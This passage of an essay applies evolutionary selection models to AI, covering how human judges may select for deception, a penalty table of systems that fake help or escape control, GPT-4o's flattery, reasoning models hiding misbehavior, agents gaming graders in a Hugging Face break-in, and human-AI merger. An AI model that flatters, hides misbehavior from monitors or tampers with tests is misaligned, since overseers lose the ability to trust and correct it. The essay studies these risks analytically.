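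High fitness would not make such programs safe. If one bad program can cause a catastrophe, it can do so even when almost all the others are excellent. Fitness also measures only what people reward, so Harris next considers deception.

### Why human judges may select for deception

Suppose a program can gain computing power in two ways, by being useful and by fooling the people who judge it. In Harris's model, the two gains add up, and a program can inherit either ability without the other. To use invented numbers, if usefulness can bring up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 2, the highest possible total is 12. Under the locking assumptions, the population approaches that total, which requires both abilities to approach their maximum. Selection therefore favors a deceptive program that gains 12 units over an equally useful honest one that gains 10.

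The result depends on how the gains from helping and deceiving people combine. If judges caught most deceivers and gave them nothing, selection would work against deception. But the model is probably too optimistic because in it these abilities are separate, while a program that understands people well enough to help them also knows more about how to mislead them.

Harris suggests using objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of people's opinions to decide which programs reproduce. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. This is sensible where such tests exist. Nobody has an objective test for good advice to a grieving widow, so developers who relied only on such tests would have to neglect much of what people want from AI.

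The model leaves out communication between programs and the merging of their code, both of which are common among today's AI systems. Useful and deceptive tricks can therefore spread from one lineage to another.

Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion about punishment. Another part of their model has no disasters, but people let a system leave fewer copies if they judge it to be self-directed. They misjudge 10 percent of systems. A system loses 10 percent of its copies by helping, 15 percent by faking help, and 20 percent by escaping human control. The table shows how many copies each kind of system leaves, compared with a self-directed system that nobody punishes.

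| Penalty | Self-directed | Really helps | Fakes help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

In this model, a weak penalty doesn't deter selfishness, and a very strong one favors systems that fake helpfulness, because people sometimes punish a helpful system by mistake but never catch a fake. Helpful systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. If people caught some of the fakes, they could punish more severely without favoring fakery, so better inspection is more useful than harsher punishment.

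The penalties have an effect only while they last. Suppose helping reduces the number of copies made of a system by 5 percent each generation, nobody rewards helping any longer, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation. The ratio of helpful to selfish systems would then fall to about 8 percent of its starting value within that human generation.

### Flattery, concealment and gamed tests

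Real AI systems have done roughly what these models predict, but selection was only sometimes the cause. Selection changes which AI systems people keep and copy, whereas training changes the weights of a single system.

Both training and human selection between versions can make a chatbot flatter its users. Developers often train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI released an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and later wrote that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably made the problem worse. Human selection also favored this version. OpenAI tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and released it even though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. A few days later, the company selected against the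 flattering version by withdrawing it.

So far, concealment has mostly been an effect of training. Lo and Zhao cite 2025 OpenAI research on models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the researchers strongly penalized misbehavior that was visible in this reasoning, the models learned to hide the misbehavior instead of giving it up. The outcome looks like the bottom row of the penalty table, although the models were not competing with one another. Selection would occur if a developer compared several models and built the next generation from the one whose written reasoning showed the least misbehavior.

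The break-in at Hugging Face shows AI systems gaming their graders. METR found in August 2026 that the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, and Lo and Zhao add that the agents also tried to fool the grading system or tamper with it. The agents probably acquired this tendency in earlier training, which rewards models for high scores on many graded tasks. They did not acquire it through selection during the test, because agents that cheated left no more descendants than those that didn't. Selection would favor cheating later if developers preferred models that scored high by cheating.

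The episode also shows a limit of Harris's proposal. An impersonal test may give a program no reason to fool people, but a program pursuing a high score can still attack the test, and this attack harmed a company that had no connection to the test.

### Selected for submission

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from the pressure to please. Living things have to find food and repair themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives to do so. Because they compete for food and mates, many have also evolved an urge to dominate, which Heylighen sees in animal pecking orders and the wars of kings.

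A language model has no such history. If the power fails, it stops and makes no effort to find more electricity. Its goals come from its users, and people choose models for being useful to them. Heylighen concludes that this selection pressure makes AI "submissive" rather than domineering. He sees a danger that a slavishly agreeable chatbot will encourage people in delusions or despair.

The evidence on flattery, concealment and gaming fits this account fairly well. In all three cases models pursued approval or a score, and nothing suggests that they sought power for its own sake. However, a submissive AI could still harm other people to please its user, and those people would need protection from it. It could also seek money, computing power or influence because they would help with a task it had been given.

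Heylighen replies that this last fear depends on a machine working out every possible way to reach a single goal, which no computer could do. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A real intelligence therefore needs values to decide what is worth considering, and language models learn those values, along with their knowledge, from human writing.

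Heylighen's chess example weakens his argument. Chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, yet they beat every human player while pursuing a single goal, and they capture pieces because that helps them win. Learning from human writing doesn't guarantee good values either, because people have written about cruelty and ambition as well as kindness. Heylighen explains convincingly where animals get an urge to dominate, but he argues less convincingly that AI without this urge could not do similar damage.

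Butler's claim that machines will treat people kindly is *partly borne out*. AI systems help most of their users most of the time, but they also flatter them, sometimes hide misbehavior and occasionally harm other people. Butler's reason, that machines depend on people, is half right. This dependence lets people choose which machines to copy, and they mostly copy the useful ones, but how much they benefit depends on how well they can tell real help from a good imitation. Butler was also describing machines that already ruled, and no such machines exist to test the claim on.

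### People and AI as one unit

In all these arguments, people and machines are two populations that can help or harm each other. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers whether they could merge into one. In earlier mergers of this kind, genes that had copied themselves separately joined to form chromosomes, and two kinds of microbe combined to form the complex cells of animals and plants. Each time, the parts lost most of their independence, and selection began to act on the whole.

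Rainey argues that people and AI could take this step without any change to human biology. Giving every child a personal AI that contained what the parents' AI had learned would be enough. Each person and their AI would then form a pair, and these pairs would meet Lewontin's conditions because they would differ, some would leave more offspring than others, and the offspring would resemble their parents. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones to their children with the apps and data still on them.

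An experiment with bacteria shows how selecting two partners as a pair can keep one from displacing the other. Rainey's colleagues put red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every two days they let half of the 60 communities die out and started two new ones from each survivor. Green bacteria grow faster. When the researchers picked the survivors at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, both colors survived despite green's advantage.

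If an AI could spread only through its owner's children, it would gain nothing by harming the owner, because the two would succeed or fail together. That would be a firmer basis for kindness than the general dependence described in Butler's letter. But selection would reward the AI for helping its owner have children, whether or not the owner was happy.

Today's AI is far from this arrangement. A company can update millions of assistants overnight, so a personal AI gets most of its traits from the company and few from the owner's parents. Developers would replace the underlying model dozens of times before a child grew up. Most people also use one of a few models, which leaves little variation between pairs. Parents could still pass memories and settings to their children, but these would be a small part of the AI.

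*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) suggests that businesses are a more likely starting point. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not normally produce offspring. Franchises already copy a business from a manual, but the manual cannot run the new branch. If a company's routines, knowledge and decisions were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system elsewhere and recruit new staff around it. The new business would resemble its parent, and competition would favor the combinations of AI and staff that produced the most successful offspring. Rainey expects such businesses to hire and keep employees who follow the AI's routines.

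Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a merger may not end up in charge. When two microbes formed the first complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. People might likewise become an essential but subordinate part of a unit that AI directs. But Michael Hochberg, who developed the idea with Rainey, says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many earlier mergers involved a loss of independence and led to more stable forms of life. Even in a stable merger, though, the parts can be harmed, as when a cell breaks down mitochondria that work badly.

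Rainey's idea resembles Butler's 1865 essay, in which machines are extra limbs and human beings evolve by adding them. Butler's version lacks a form of heredity, because children aren't born with their parents' machines. In Rainey's version, children inherit their parents' AI. The two also disagree about control, since Butler assumed that a person would always direct the limbs. Butler's claim that machines are limbs and never rivals is *partly borne out*. Most AI systems extend what their users can do, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on a plan that no person had given them.
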